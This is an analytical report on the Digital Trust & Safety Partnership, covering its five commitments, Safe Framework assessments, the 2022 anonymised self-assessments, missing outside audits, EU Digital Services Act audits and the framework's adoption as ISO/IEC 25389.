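# The Digital Trust &amp; Safety Partnership as a precedent for AI industry safety frameworks

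## 2021: the partnership, its five commitments and its method of assessment

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP) is a consortium of technology companies that have agreed on a common way of organising and checking their work against harmful content and behaviour on their services. Nine companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, launched it in February 2021. Members accept five general commitments, choose how to meet them, and assess the results using a shared method called the Safe Framework. The partnership published the framework in December 2021, and it became an international standard in 2025.

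In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most capable AI models. Google and Microsoft had also helped found the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership more than two years earlier. The partnership faced early on a problem that any such body will face: companies that write their own rules and assess their own work have to give outsiders some reason to believe the assessments.

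### What trust and safety teams do, and what they lacked

Trust and safety teams deal with harmful content and behaviour on online services. They write rules for users, run abuse-reporting tools, review reports, hear appeals and, ideally, warn colleagues about risky features before launch. The name goes back to online marketplaces. In an interview with Tews (2026), *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, the partnership's executive director, David Sullivan, said eBay was among the first companies with such teams, more than twenty years ago, when "trust" largely meant whether a buyer could rely on a seller. His colleague Farzaneh Badiei added that content moderation, or deciding what stays up, is only one part of the job. A platform that removes posts arbitrarily may be safe but still lose its users' trust.

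The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety*, which uses the partnership's definition of the field, reports teams ranging from 10 to 40,000 people. Large companies spent between $100 million and $5 billion on trust and safety, while most small and medium ones spent between $1 million and $5 million.

Few people outside these teams knew how they worked. Sullivan (2022), in *This is why you need to know more about digital trust*, conceded as much, and held up cybersecurity as the field to copy, because shared practices and assessments had helped it mature. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Safety Risk Assessment in Action* (2023) names the models that the partnership had in mind. One was the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Another was the ISO 27000 family of information security standards. Between them, these gave security teams a common structure and allowed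 auditors to certify companies. A third model came from accounting: the COSO framework, which companies use to check their internal controls over financial reporting. (Sullivan co-signed the foreword of the Forum's report, so its account of the partnership is close to the partnership's own.)

Sullivan gave a practical reason for wanting the same in trust and safety. Only a handful of experts studied terrorist use of the internet before the rise of ISIS, or medical misinformation before COVID-19. A company of modest size cannot employ a specialist for every possible crisis, but it can have a process for noticing a new risk, writing a rule about it and enforcing the rule. Sullivan also had a political reason. At least 48 countries had pursued new rules for technology companies in the previous year, and he feared that the rules would contradict one another. He preferred industry standards that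 national laws could draw on.

The comparison with cybersecurity is limited, though, because a company and its customers will usually agree that a stolen password file is a failure but often disagree about whether a given post is harmful. Sullivan started from the observation that everybody wants a safer internet but few agree on what that means. The partnership chose not to try to resolve this disagreement, and that choice shaped what it built afterwards.

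### The launch and the members

The partnership's founders were Discord, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Pinterest, Reddit, Shopify, Twitter and Vimeo. The Washington Examiner's *Tech giants combine forces to craft rules* noted that both parties in the US Congress were then considering changes to Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Axios' *Tech giants list principles for handling harmful content* (2021) presents the partnership as a way for the companies to respond to lawmakers and win back public trust. Alex Feerst, a former general counsel of the publishing platform Medium who was advising the group, similarly hoped that concrete information about what companies do would build trust between them and government.

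LinkedIn and Patreon joined after the launch, according to Humanity in Action's *The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership announces David Sullivan*, a notice about Sullivan's appointment in August 2021. In December 2021 the partnership had eleven members: Discord, Google, LinkedIn, Meta (renamed from Facebook that autumn), Microsoft, Patreon, Pinterest, Reddit, Shopify, Twitter and Vimeo. Shopify hosts online shops, Vimeo hosts video, Patreon lets people pay writers and musicians by subscription, and Discord runs chat servers, so rules detailed enough to suit one of them would have been useless to another.

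Little is public about how the consortium runs itself. Neither Axios nor Humanity in Action reported who sits on its board, what members pay or how many people it employs. Sullivan had worked on outside checks before, during nearly a decade at the Global Network Initiative. He helped to put its assessment process into practice, according to Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado. The initiative brings companies and human rights groups together to address government demands for censorship and user data. Independent assessors examine each company, and a board that includes outsiders then decides whether the company is implementing the initiative's principles in good faith.

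In the interview with Tews, Badiei described the partnership, by contrast, as an industry consortium that consults civil society, and rejected the label "multi-stakeholder initiative". Some accounts use that label, including eco's *topDNS Best Practice Series* (2026), a readout of a webinar that the German internet industry association held with the partnership's staff. By 2026 full membership was open only to companies that operate services, with a separate affiliate tier for others. Human rights groups and academics can therefore comment on the partnership's practices, but they cannot be full members.

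### Five commitments and 35 practices

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership set out its commitments in the *Trust & Safety Best Practices Framework*. For each commitment, the framework gives examples of practices a company might adopt, 35 in all.

1. **Product development.** The company identifies and evaluates risks from content and conduct while it builds a product, and adjusts the product accordingly. Two of the nine practices here are bringing the trust and safety team in at an early stage and giving users tools such as blocking and muting.
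2. **Governance.** The company adopts processes for making and changing its rules that it can explain, including which team is responsible. Among the seven practices are describing the rules in easy language and seeking advice on them from civil society groups.
3. **Enforcement.** The company runs operations that put its rules into effect. The nine practices include an easy way to report abuse, appeals against decisions, and counselling or job rotation for the people who review disturbing material.
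4. **Improvement.** The company assesses its own processes and betters them. One of the five practices is using risk assessments to decide where to send staff and money as new dangers emerge.
5. **Transparency.** The company publishes its policies and reports periodically on what it has done. The five practices include regular transparency reports, notice to users whose posts it has acted against, and support for academic researchers.

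Every member accepts all five commitments but does not have to adopt any particular practice, and a company may use methods that are not on the partnership's list. The partnership explained its reasoning years later to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in a consultation on the regulator's codes for illegal content. It argued that not every practice suits every product, and that a regulator that makes companies justify each departure from a fixed list will burden services with unusual designs and discourage new safety ideas. The World Economic Forum gives the example of community self-moderation, which makes little sense for a file storage service because it has no community.

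That is a fair argument, and a list of 35 compulsory items would probably have driven off half the members. But the freedom makes it harder to hold a company to its word. A platform that closes its data to academics, for example, has dropped one of the five transparency practices, yet it can still claim to keep the transparency commitment by other means, and the text gives outsiders no firm basis for disputing that. Many of the practices also carry qualifiers such as "where appropriate" or "where feasible".

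Companies were also free to set their own content rules. Feerst told Axios that they could define hate speech or misinformation differently and still agree on whether each had institutional practices for dealing with them. The partnership never meant to judge whether a particular post should have been removed. Its definition of risk fits this approach because it covers illegal, dangerous or otherwise harmful content and behaviour that the relevant policies and terms of service prohibit. Read literally, the definition excludes harms that a company's own rules permit. A platform that stopped banning some kind of abuse would therefore have fewer risks to manage, and its processes could look as orderly as before.

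The commitments also set no limit on the amount of harm. The improvement practices include methods for evaluating the accuracy and effectiveness of policies and operations, so a diligent member will collect figures on how often its moderators make mistakes, but the partnership doesn't specify what error rate is too high. An assessment can establish that a company has an appeals process, that someone is in charge of it and that staff follow it. This doesn't show whether appeals are decided correctly or whether users see less abuse than a year ago. There was a case for limiting the commitments to process in 2021, because Reddit, Shopify and Facebook were very unlikely to agree on common definitions of misinformation, and a process can outlast the crisis that prompted it.

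### How an assessment works

The commitments did not specify how to assess whether a member was keeping them. The partnership addressed this with the Safe Framework of December 2021, a procedure for examining a company's practices. The first half of the procedure is deciding how deep the examination should go.

A company first chooses the scope of its assessment, which may be a flagship product, a bundle of products, or a central team that serves several products. This choice limits what the result can show, since a finding about one product is not evidence about the company's other products. It also makes two companies hard to compare if one assessed a single app and the other a department.

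Next comes what the partnership calls tailoring. The company rates two things as low, medium or high:

- **Size and scale**, which depends on annual revenue and the number of employees for the product or service in scope.
- **Product impact**, which depends on the number of users and on features that bring risk or complexity. A questionnaire on the product's features and policies helps to establish this second part.

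The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership counts the number of users towards a service's impact, not its size. It raised this distinction with Ofcom, which had proposed to define large services by their user numbers. A service with a small payroll can have a very large audience, and the partnership wanted to treat the audience as a source of risk and the payroll as a limit on what the company can afford.

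The two ratings form a three-by-three grid, and each cell corresponds to one of three assessment levels. Level 1 is a summary review, Level 3 is the broadest and most detailed, and Level 2 falls between them. The level is an initial recommendation, which the company may adjust to reflect other circumstances of its business, so in a self-assessment the company being assessed makes the final decision on depth.

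A start-up with thirty employees and little revenue might have a live-video app used by tens of millions of teenagers. It would rate low on size but high on impact, both because of its audience and because moderators cannot review live video before people see it. A scale based only on danger would put the app at Level 3, and one based only on resources would put it at Level 1. The grid combines the two, so the start-up's limited resources count in favour of a lighter review even though they do nothing to protect the teenagers.

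The World Economic Forum defends the arrangement on competition grounds, arguing that the richest companies would have an advantage if every risky product required the most expensive assessment. At the 2026 webinar, someone asked Sullivan the opposite question, whether a small provider's users deserve a similar level of safety. eco reports that he said the intention was to fit the work to a company's capacity without reducing its responsibility, and that Badiei added that a small company is more likely to do an assessment than to opt out if the assessment is manageable. Both answers make a reasonable case for the arrangement as a way to get small companies to take part, but outsiders still cannot tell from the assessment level alone how dangerous a product is. Company size is a separate axis, so two products with the same reach and features can receive assessments of different depth if one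 owner is richer than the other.

Once the level is settled, the assessment proceeds in five stages. Appeals against moderation decisions make a convenient illustration.

1. **Discover.** The assessors gather information, with a common bank of questions to start from. For appeals they might collect the written policy and interview the team that handles them.
2. **Identify.** They work out which practices the company uses and which risks bear on them, for instance that wrongly suspended sellers lose income while they wait.
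3. **Assess.** They judge how well the practices deal with those risks.
4. **Test.** They check whether the controls, meaning the safeguards built into a process, are strong and effective in operation. They could draw a sample of past appeals and see whether a second reviewer really looked at each one.
5. **Report.** They write up results and findings.

Testing takes place only at Levels 2 and 3, so the step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters more than the step from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 1 review relies on documents and on what staff say about their own work, so an appeals process that is in the manual but no longer used could pass. Testing is also the costly part. The World Economic Forum notes that it requires people with expertise in risk and compliance, whom a thirty-person start-up is unlikely to employ. The 2021 design has lasted, since the contents of ISO/IEC's standard *Information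 technology — The safe framework* (2025) list the same tailoring steps and the same five stages.

None of these five stages requires an outside assessor, and in the first round, in 2022, companies' own staff carried out all of them.

### The roadmap to outside assessment

The partnership planned for outsiders to assess the companies after they had assessed themselves. Its seven-step roadmap started with identifying good practices and finished with third-party assessment. According to the Washington Examiner, the launch announcement had already promised internal and external reviews, and a "state of the industry report" before the end of 2021. Feerst said that an impartial outside reviewer would assess how well the companies were living up to their commitments.

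That order makes sense. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and in early 2021 trust and safety had neither an agreed list of practices nor a method for examining them. Companies that had never reviewed their own processes in this way would also learn more from a first internal attempt than from an external assessment. The order's weakness is that the companies control every finding until the last step, which they have the most reason to delay.

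Observers and the partnership itself agreed that external assessment was important. Axios ended its launch report by saying that only third-party audits could determine whether the companies were really succeeding. In February 2022, Sullivan wrote that the public and policy-makers would be right to be sceptical of a process confined to companies. Members were then conducting their internal reviews, and he said the partnership was still working toward using external assessors.

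## 2022 to 2026: self-assessments, the promised outside checks and legal audits

### The first self-assessments

In July 2022 the partnership published *The Safe Assessments*, its first report on how well members were keeping the five commitments. Ten companies had assessed themselves using the Safe Framework. *Tech Firms Take First Step Toward Self-Regulation on Trust & Safety* (Morar, 2022) names every company that was a member in December 2021 except Patreon, which may have stayed a member without taking part. The partnership combined the ten sets of results and left out the companies' names, so readers could not tell how an individual company, such as Reddit, was doing.

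The partnership treated the round as a learning exercise, according to the World Economic Forum, and let each company choose what to examine. Some examined one or more products, while others examined all or part of a central trust and safety team. Some covered all 35 practices and others only a selection. The work took up to several months. The people who already ran content policy or trust and safety policy often did it, so in those companies staff were grading practices that they or their close colleagues had built.

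They graded on a common scale of five stages. The examples on the right, which again use appeals, are only illustrations.

| Stage | Meaning | How a company might handle appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Incomplete, informal or inconsistent | A moderator looks again if a user complains loudly enough |
| 2. Repeatable | The practice occurs, but without a standard process | Staff handle appeals in roughly the same way, out of habit |
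| 3. Defined | A documented process, in use across the organisation | A written procedure covers every product |
| 4. Managed | Regular reviews, with feedback used to correct faults | A manager samples past appeals and deals with the causes of errors |
| 5. Optimized | Continuous improvement with new ideas and technology | The team uses lessons from appeals to redesign rules and tools |

The scale had no objective criteria for individual practices, so two companies with identical appeals processes could give themselves a 3 and a 4 without breaking any rule. The partnership listed a clearer scale among the improvements it wanted to make. It also acknowledged that companies had assessed different things in different ways, which limited comparison between them.

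The companies rated themselves highest on the core work of content moderation. They had teams responsible for content policy, described their rules publicly, and had the people and tools to enforce them. They also told users when they took action against those users' posts. As the World Economic Forum points out, a trust and safety team can do most of this with little help from anyone else.

Ratings were lower where the trust and safety team depended on others. Most companies were still formalising how trust and safety staff worked with the engineers and managers who build products. Companies were also further along in using risk assessments to shape products than in using them to allocate money and staff. Some assessed risks when they had a product launch or another big event, but recognised that they needed a more regular process, such as a yearly review of their top risks.

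Three of the least mature practices involved bringing the views of users and outside groups into policy. Support for academics and other researchers received the lowest rating. Publishing that rating was candid, and it makes the report more believable than uniformly high ratings would have. But weak support for researchers also makes the rest of the report harder to check, because researchers with good access to a platform are among the few outsiders who could test a company's account of itself.

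Merging the results also hid differences between companies. If five companies rate their appeals process 1 and the other five rate theirs 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had rated themselves 3, but in the first case half the companies have no dependable way to appeal. Users therefore learn very little from the average about the particular service they use. Companies learn more from assessing themselves, and some members planned new oversight arrangements as a result. They also expected to emphasize practices that overlapped with new legal requirements, which suggests that regulation was already setting some of their priorities.

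### Morar's criticism and the partnership's replies

David Morar, a private governance researcher then affiliated with the R Street Institute, a US think tank, published a broadly sympathetic assessment of the report in September 2022. He wrote that much of what the public knew about trust and safety had until then come from leaks, whistleblowers and journalists, and he thought the industry had perhaps become serious about regulating itself. He pointed to privacy, where industry-leaning but formally independent organisations had helped build a profession and a body of research.

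Morar's main objection was that readers could not check the findings or tell which of the ten companies were more advanced than the others. To him, the findings showed an industry that, "unsurprisingly", believed it was on the right track. He called third-party assessments "the bare minimum" if the partnership wanted legitimacy beyond its usefulness to its own members. He would have accepted outside assessments published only at the level of the whole industry, but he wanted experts on auditing and other outsiders to help design them. If the partnership later began certifying companies, he wanted research first on which practices matter, as opposed to the ones the industry is interested in publishing.

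*A Portfolio Approach to Trusted Intermediaries for Online Content and Conduct* (Sullivan, 2025) gives part of the partnership's case for withholding information, though Sullivan, the executive director, wrote it in a personal capacity. He argues that too much transparency can guide people who want to evade a company's rules against abuse. An earlier commentary he wrote with Badiei and Feerst gives other reasons, including the safety of trust and safety staff and the privacy of the users they moderate.

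These concerns are real, since a spammer would benefit from knowing which signals trigger a spam filter, but they don't justify everything that the 2022 report left out. It is hard to see how an abuser would benefit from learning that a named company rates its support for researchers as "ad hoc". Sullivan himself proposes finding credible partners who can see confidential material on the public's behalf. An outside assessor would have much the same role, so his argument is a much stronger case for limiting what an assessor publishes than for having no assessor.

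Morar also wanted civil society groups to have a larger role. The partnership had consulted some of them and hired someone to do so, but he thought independent experts should be an integral part of the institution. The partnership has since widened its consultation. It sought public comment on a glossary of more than 100 trust and safety terms, and told Ofcom that it had used suggestions from academics, companies and regulators, including Ofcom's own staff. In June 2025 it and the Global Network Initiative brought regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups together in Brussels. The two organisations also run a yearly forum on rights and risks in Europe. In their report on the 2026 forum, the Global Network Initiative and Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (2026) present participants' recommendations, which they say are not their own. These steps let outsiders comment on the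 partnership's work but don't give them a role in assessing its members.

Morar also warned that when companies in one industry cooperate on policy, they may all end up with the same approach, a danger he called "cartelization". This worry conflicts with his first. The partnership partly addresses it by letting each member write its own content rules and choose its own practices, but that freedom is a large part of why the 2022 results can't be compared. Strict common criteria would let readers rank the companies, but would also push a chat service and an online shop towards the same procedures. An outside assessor could ease the conflict by checking whether each company's claims about itself are true, which doesn't require every company to work in the same way.

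### What became of the outside assessments

Before the self-assessments came out, Sullivan wrote for the World Economic Forum (2022) that there was "no substitute for independent, objective and measurable assessments". The July 2022 report listed the design and use of third-party assessments as the next step, and the partnership aimed to run a pilot in 2023. That year the World Economic Forum still described the partnership's practices as "verified through internal and independent third-party assessments", although the only assessments it reported were the internal ones of 2022.

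In its reply to the regulator Ofcom, written no earlier than July 2023, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership said its members "already undertake review of risk management externally and internally". This was the closest it came to claiming that outside reviews were under way. It did not say who carried out the external reviews or which members had them. The phrase could equally refer to an assessment under the Safe Framework, a legally required audit or a consultant's visit.

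Sullivan reports no third-party assessment of a member in his 2025 article, although it would have been a natural place to report progress. He judges voluntary initiatives by their effectiveness, legitimacy and accountability, which includes auditing and certification. He notes with approval that an independent auditor has examined the list of digital fingerprints that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit organisation, keeps to help companies detect child sexual abuse images. On research access, he cites the 2022 self-assessments as evidence that companies have a long way to go.

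The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership also didn't announce one in its social media posts between April and November 2025. Those posts cover the new international standard, an alliance with a Japanese trust and safety association, and a working group on settling disputes between platforms and users. The published version of Sullivan and Badiei's April 2026 interview with Tews doesn't mention the subject.

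No results from a third-party assessment of a member under the partnership's scheme are known to be public, and there is no public account of who might have carried one out or how many companies took part. Assessments may still have taken place, since a company could have hired an assessor and kept the findings private. An unpublished assessment might well improve the company's work, but it gives the public no more reason to believe the company.

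Other voluntary schemes had already gone further. At the Global Network Initiative, which deals with government demands on companies, accredited independent assessors interview staff and read internal documents, then write a confidential report that includes case studies. Board members from outside the companies read each report and send questions to the assessors and the company before the board meets to judge it. The initiative publishes a report at the end of each cycle. The cycle the World Economic Forum describes covered 11 companies. In its *Statement on the Release of Digital Services Act Risk and Audit Reports*, the initiative said this process had begun more than fifteen years earlier.

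The process takes place only every three years, so some of the evidence is out of date by the time the board sees it, and the public can't read the assessors' full reports. It also covers a narrower subject than trust and safety, and companies may be more willing to share files about resisting a government than files about failing to stop abuse. Still, it shows that technology companies will let outsiders examine confidential material without being legally required to.

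New Zealand's voluntary code of practice on online harms, completed in March 2022, provides a lighter form of outside review. Signatories file yearly compliance reports and select an independent organisation to review them. Google, Meta and Twitter, all founding members of the partnership, signed the code and so accepted outside review in New Zealand, while the partnership itself has published only their anonymous self-assessments. However, the New Zealand reviewer examines the companies' own reports, which is less thorough than testing how their systems work.

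### Staff cuts and a changing membership

Three months after the self-assessments came out, Elon Musk bought Twitter. Within weeks he dismissed about half of its employees, including some who worked on trust and safety. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes Mark Zuckerberg as following Musk's example on a smaller scale and more cautiously. Sullivan wrote in 2025 about budget cuts across the industry.

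Twitter's ratings described its operation before Musk arrived and were soon out of date. The partnership had merged them into a combined result, so the public had no baseline to compare with the company's later condition. If the 2022 report had shown Twitter's enforcement at "managed", a journalist could have asked a year later whether it still deserved that rating.

The commitments gave the partnership little basis for acting, because they set no minimum number of staff and no penalty for falling short. The closest practice is for companies to use risk assessments when allocating resources, but a company can do so and still decide to allocate less.

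Platformer cites an NBC report that found hundreds of posts an hour advertising child sexual abuse material on X, formerly Twitter, after X had parted ways with the supplier whose technology it had used to detect such material. X told NBC that it would use its own technology instead. The partnership's practice on detection asks companies to identify areas that warrant advance detection "where feasible and appropriate", and the partnership told Ofcom that it doesn't prescribe particular technologies. A company could therefore drop a supplier, get worse at detecting abuse material, and still point to a practice that matches the text.

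The partnership could in principle have criticised a member in public or asked it to leave. Either step is risky for a voluntary body, because a company that leaves is no longer bound by the commitments, and others may leave too if they expect the same treatment. Morar described the membership as growing in September 2022, but growth is weak evidence of success when a company can join by accepting five general commitments, without having to publish anything about its own results.

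### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act made outside audits compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest, and the company must give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor checks whether the service has met its obligations under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks the service creates for society. The company must publish the audit report and either make the changes the auditor recommends or explain why it won't.

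Under the Act, an auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. "Positive with comments" roughly corresponds to what accountants call a qualified opinion, meaning that the auditor is satisfied overall but has reservations. "Negative" roughly corresponds to an adverse opinion, meaning that the service has failed to comply. A negative conclusion about one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a service with a "negative" opinion may have failed on one point or many.

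In the first round, which the companies published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 audited services received a qualified or adverse opinion. Eleven of the 19 belonged to companies that had assessed themselves in 2022:

- **Google:** Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping
- **Meta:** Facebook and Instagram
- **Microsoft:** Bing
- **LinkedIn, Pinterest and X:** one service each

Since only one service in the whole group escaped criticism, at least ten of these eleven did not.

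The self-assessments measured how well organised a company's practices were, while the audits measured compliance with a law that did not yet apply in 2022, so the audit findings don't prove that the companies had rated themselves too generously. A company can have a mature appeals process that lacks something the Act requires. The audits did provide a result for each named service, from someone outside the company, with reasons that a critic could cite against the company. Because the audits are yearly, readers can also follow whether a company has dealt with a particular finding.

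The two systems also overlap. The partnership told Ofcom that some members, which it did not name, had used its practices and the Safe Framework in the risk assessments that the Act requires. Auditors then have to judge whether those assessments comply with the law. For these members, a legal audit may have been the first time an outsider examined work based on the Safe Framework and published an opinion on it.

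The Act also addresses the worry that disclosure helps abusers. A company may leave out of its published report anything that would expose a serious security weakness or harm users, as long as regulators receive the complete version. This makes the regulator the kind of trusted stand-in for the public that Sullivan had in mind.

The audits also have weaknesses. The company selects and pays its auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, although the first round's opinions do not look lenient. Auditors also have to decide what counts as a "reasonable" or "proportionate" measure against risks such as disinformation, and in the first year they had no earlier audits for comparison. Two firms could judge the same practice differently, a milder form of the consistency problem in the 2022 self-assessments. Participants at the 2025 forum in Europe discussed the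 first risk assessments under the Act, and one of their main conclusions was that data was still missing.

Sullivan complains more broadly that companies now write separate transparency reports for many jurisdictions (he counts 17 on one of Meta's pages) without a clear effect on safety. His complaint about reports also applies to audits, because an auditor can confirm that a company complies with the Act without showing that its users come to less harm. The Global Network Initiative was more hopeful when the first audit reports appeared, and expected civil society groups, regulators and users to find opportunities in them for further work with the companies.

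Article 37 also leaves much uncovered. Discord, Reddit, Shopify and Vimeo had all assessed themselves in 2022, but none was among the 19 services in the first round. Sullivan argues that compulsory risk assessments would raise First Amendment problems in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that required companies to write reports on the dangers their products posed to children, because the law compelled speech. For smaller services, and for much of what American users see, a voluntary assessment may be the only kind available.

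## 2024 to 2026: the framework becomes an international standard

In June 2025 the Safe Framework became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389. National standards organisations agree on common technical standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, adopted the text. The partnership still had no published outside assessment of a member, but its method was now published under the names of two respected institutions. How reassuring this is depends on how closely national bodies examined the text and what it requires of companies.

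### A vote on a finished text

Most ISO standards start in a committee, where national experts work on a draft until the committee reaches consensus. The draft then goes to a wider vote as a draft international standard. At least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve it, according to ISO (2025). Groups with no product to sell can influence the wording during drafting. 5Rights' *New ISO/IEC standard provides framework for privacy-preserving age assurance* reports that the children's charity contributed to a standard on checking users' ages.

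The partnership instead used JTC 1's process for "publicly available specifications", which lets an outside organisation submit a document it has already written. The rules in ISO/IEC (2024) require two ballots. National bodies first vote on whether to recognise the organisation as a submitter, considering, among other things, its openness and its handling of intellectual property. They then vote on the document itself, which comes with a report explaining how it meets the committee's criteria for quality and consensus.

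The submitter may withdraw the document at any point before publication and may ask for the text to stay unchanged throughout. ISO/IEC JTC 1 promises on *Industry*, its page for such organisations, that the final text will not diverge from the submitted document without the submitter's consent. National bodies could therefore approve, reject or comment on the Safe Framework, but they couldn't rewrite it over the partnership's objections.

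This rule makes sense for most of JTC 1's work. More than 115 standards have come through the same route, and the approved submitters include the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes specifications for the web. If its version of a specification differed from ISO's, software built to one might not work with software built to the other. That reason is much weaker for a document about how companies should run their trust and safety teams, because tougher wording in the ISO version would not have caused this kind of incompatibility.

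The partnership probably won recognition in late 2023, since a first recognition lasts two years and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025) shows the partnership's running through November 2025. DIN's *Information technology* (2024), the German standards body's project page, gives the project's start date as 30 July 2024. Voting on the text opened on 14 October 2024, according to Genorma's *Information technology — Safe framework* (2024), and closed on 7 January 2025, according to Genorma's *Information technology — Safe framework* (2025). ISO/IEC published the standard on 25 June 2025. The vote count does not appear to be public, but if the usual threshold applied, at least three quarters of the bodies that voted were in favour.

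### Comments from South Korea, China and Australia

Three national bodies sent written comments, which ISO/IEC (2025) collected in a table on the day voting closed. The column for the secretariat's replies is empty, so the published standard is the best evidence of what happened to the comments.

South Korea got the clearest answers. It asked whether the framework was for digital products or for the services derived from them, and how it related to Guide 51, the ISO/IEC guidelines for dealing with safety in standards. ISO/IEC 25389 covers both products and services, but its definitions of the two are identical except for one word, so they don't make the difference clear. A note also classifies the framework under Guide 51 as a "group safety standard", meaning one that applies to several products or a family of similar ones. The note looks like a reply to South Korea's question about Guide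 51.

China objected that the proposal used a broad concept of "trust and security" that covered cybersecurity, content and behaviour, and asked for consistency with existing network security standards. (Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, which may explain the phrase.) The published text addresses this mostly by distinguishing content and conduct risks from risks in information security, privacy, data management and AI, and it refers readers to other standards for most of the latter. This avoids an open contradiction but gives little help with cases that involve both kinds of risk, such as when a thief takes over a seller's account and uses it to cheat buyers, which is both a security failure and a trust and safety problem. eco's *Applying the DTSP Safe Framework to Hosting, Registries, and Registrars* (2026) reports that participants in the February 2026 webinar with the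 partnership's staff recognised that the two can be hard to separate in practice.

Australia was the most critical. It complained that the proposal overlapped with JTC 1's existing work, including on data management and AI, without referring to the standards already published there. It also found "safe" and "the Safe Framework" poorly defined, although both were central to the document. It suggested that the partnership consider a liaison with the JTC 1 group responsible for a common approach to trustworthiness. The published text cites AI standards and an ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness, but its 20 defined terms include neither "safe" nor "safe framework". A note explains that "trust and safety" is an industry term with its own meaning, and refers readers to Guide 51 for the ISO/IEC definition of safety.

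Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The partnership borrows some of this language when it writes that its practices can help a service "achieve tolerable risk", but it doesn't explain how to determine how much risk is tolerable or who should decide. Australia's main objection therefore still stands, and a service that follows the practices may not be safe by Guide 51's definition.

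The published text also has some minor drafting problems. It calls its thresholds for company size "proposed" and subject to refinement after the initial self-assessments, which had taken place three years earlier. The main text and an annex give different cut-offs for the same risk questionnaire, and one cross-reference is to "Annex 4", although the annexes are lettered. A committee that had reviewed the draft line by line would probably have caught these problems.

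### No certificate and no public result

ISO/IEC 25389 consists of recommendations. The five commitments are things a company "should" do, and the 35 practices are examples it "may consider". Under ISO's drafting rules, a requirement uses the word "shall". Because the standard has no requirements, an auditor cannot find a company in breach of it, and a company can say that it uses the standard after adopting only the parts that suit it. People who hear that a platform follows the standard may assume that an inspector has visited and that the platform could have failed, but the standard implies neither.

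The partnership also states that the document is not a management system standard. Such standards set out what an organisation must have in place to run some part of its work, such as assigned responsibilities, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. ISO/IEC 27001 does this for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, and certification bodies certify organisations against both. Sullivan said at the webinar that the partnership had deliberately published guidance first. According to eco, the partnership was exploring how to attach trust and safety practices to existing management system certifications.

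That could work, but the partnership would have to do more than change "should" to "shall". ISO/IEC 25389 acknowledges that no standardised methods exist for testing trust and safety practices, and leaves organisations to develop their own. Two certifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. A commercial catalogue entry for the standard also has sponsored listings for three certification companies under the heading "Get Certified". The heading may well be automatic, but it invites a misunderstanding that the partnership's own wording should prevent.

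The more important limit for the public is that the document is meant for internal use by the organisation that runs the trust and safety work. Its introduction places recommendations for public reporting on the commitments and their implementation outside its scope. This is in tension with the transparency commitment. A platform could publish the number of posts it removed while keeping private an assessment that rated its appeals process "ad hoc".

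Publishing more would not be difficult. The standard includes a report template in which assessors list findings and improvements for each commitment and rate its maturity from 1 to 5. A company could release the five ratings on a single page. The standard neither forbids nor recommends this. The only sharing it describes in the reporting stage is with "partners", to help develop industry standards.

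### The case for the standard

The partnership's staff argue for the standard mainly as a common language. Badiei, its head of outreach, told Tews that engineers and policymakers need a baseline understanding of what "blocking" or "filtering" means, and that civil society groups need it too, to hold platforms to their word. The argument is sound, because a law that orders companies to "block" something may mean hiding it in one country, deleting it everywhere or suspending the account behind it. Campaigners need to know which of these a company promised before they can show that it broke the promise.

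However, the 2025 standard does only a small part of this work. It defines terms such as "question bank" and "user volume" but not blocking, filtering, moderation or appeal. The partnership's separate glossary suits this purpose better, and Badiei said that it was also being standardised.

Another argument is that small firms can use the standard. ISO/IEC offer it for free, and the speakers at the webinar named cost as one of the main barriers to using standards. Companies with fewer resources can also choose a lighter assessment. Under the published thresholds, a company rates low on size if its annual revenue is below €25 billion and it has fewer than 10,000 employees, so Pinterest and Reddit get the same size rating as a start-up with thirty staff.

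The thresholds for a product's impact are generous too. A product with fewer than 100 million monthly registered users counts as low impact, although the Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million users in the EU alone. The user count excludes people who read or watch without logging in. A product rates as high impact if it has more than 500 million users or if the company answers yes to more than 15 of 20 questions about its purpose, audience, features and markets.

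A high rating is very hard to reach by the second path. A company can't answer yes to every question, because it can't market one product both to minors and to adults only, or offer it primarily to consumers and primarily to businesses. Two more questions concern a launch or expansion in the past year, so an established product with no recent expansion would need a yes to all 16 of the others, including whether the company markets it to children under 13 and whether its primary purpose is to arrange offline meetings or exchanges. Even the imaginary start-up with the live-video app, which seemed an obvious high-impact case, would rate medium at most. A company that knows of other dangers may still adjust its level of assessment, and the partnership expects most adjustments to be upward.

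The third argument, made at the webinar, was that a common standard could keep national laws from diverging, because governments often use standards in regulation and procurement. The speakers applied this particularly to infrastructure companies, such as the registries that manage the names under a domain like .de. A registry can't see or remove individual posts on a website, and its main power is to disable the whole address. Asking it for "content moderation" figures therefore makes little sense, and complying with a demand to act against one illegal page could cut off thousands of lawful ones. The partnership says its framework can help such companies document a reasonable process and resist excessive demands.

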